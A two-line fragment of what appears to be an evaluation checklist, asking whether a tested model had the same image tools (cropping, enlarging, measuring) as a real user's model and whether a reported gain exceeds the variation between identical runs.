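- Could the model crop, enlarge and measure the image, as a real user's model could?
- Is the gain larger than the difference between two identical runs?
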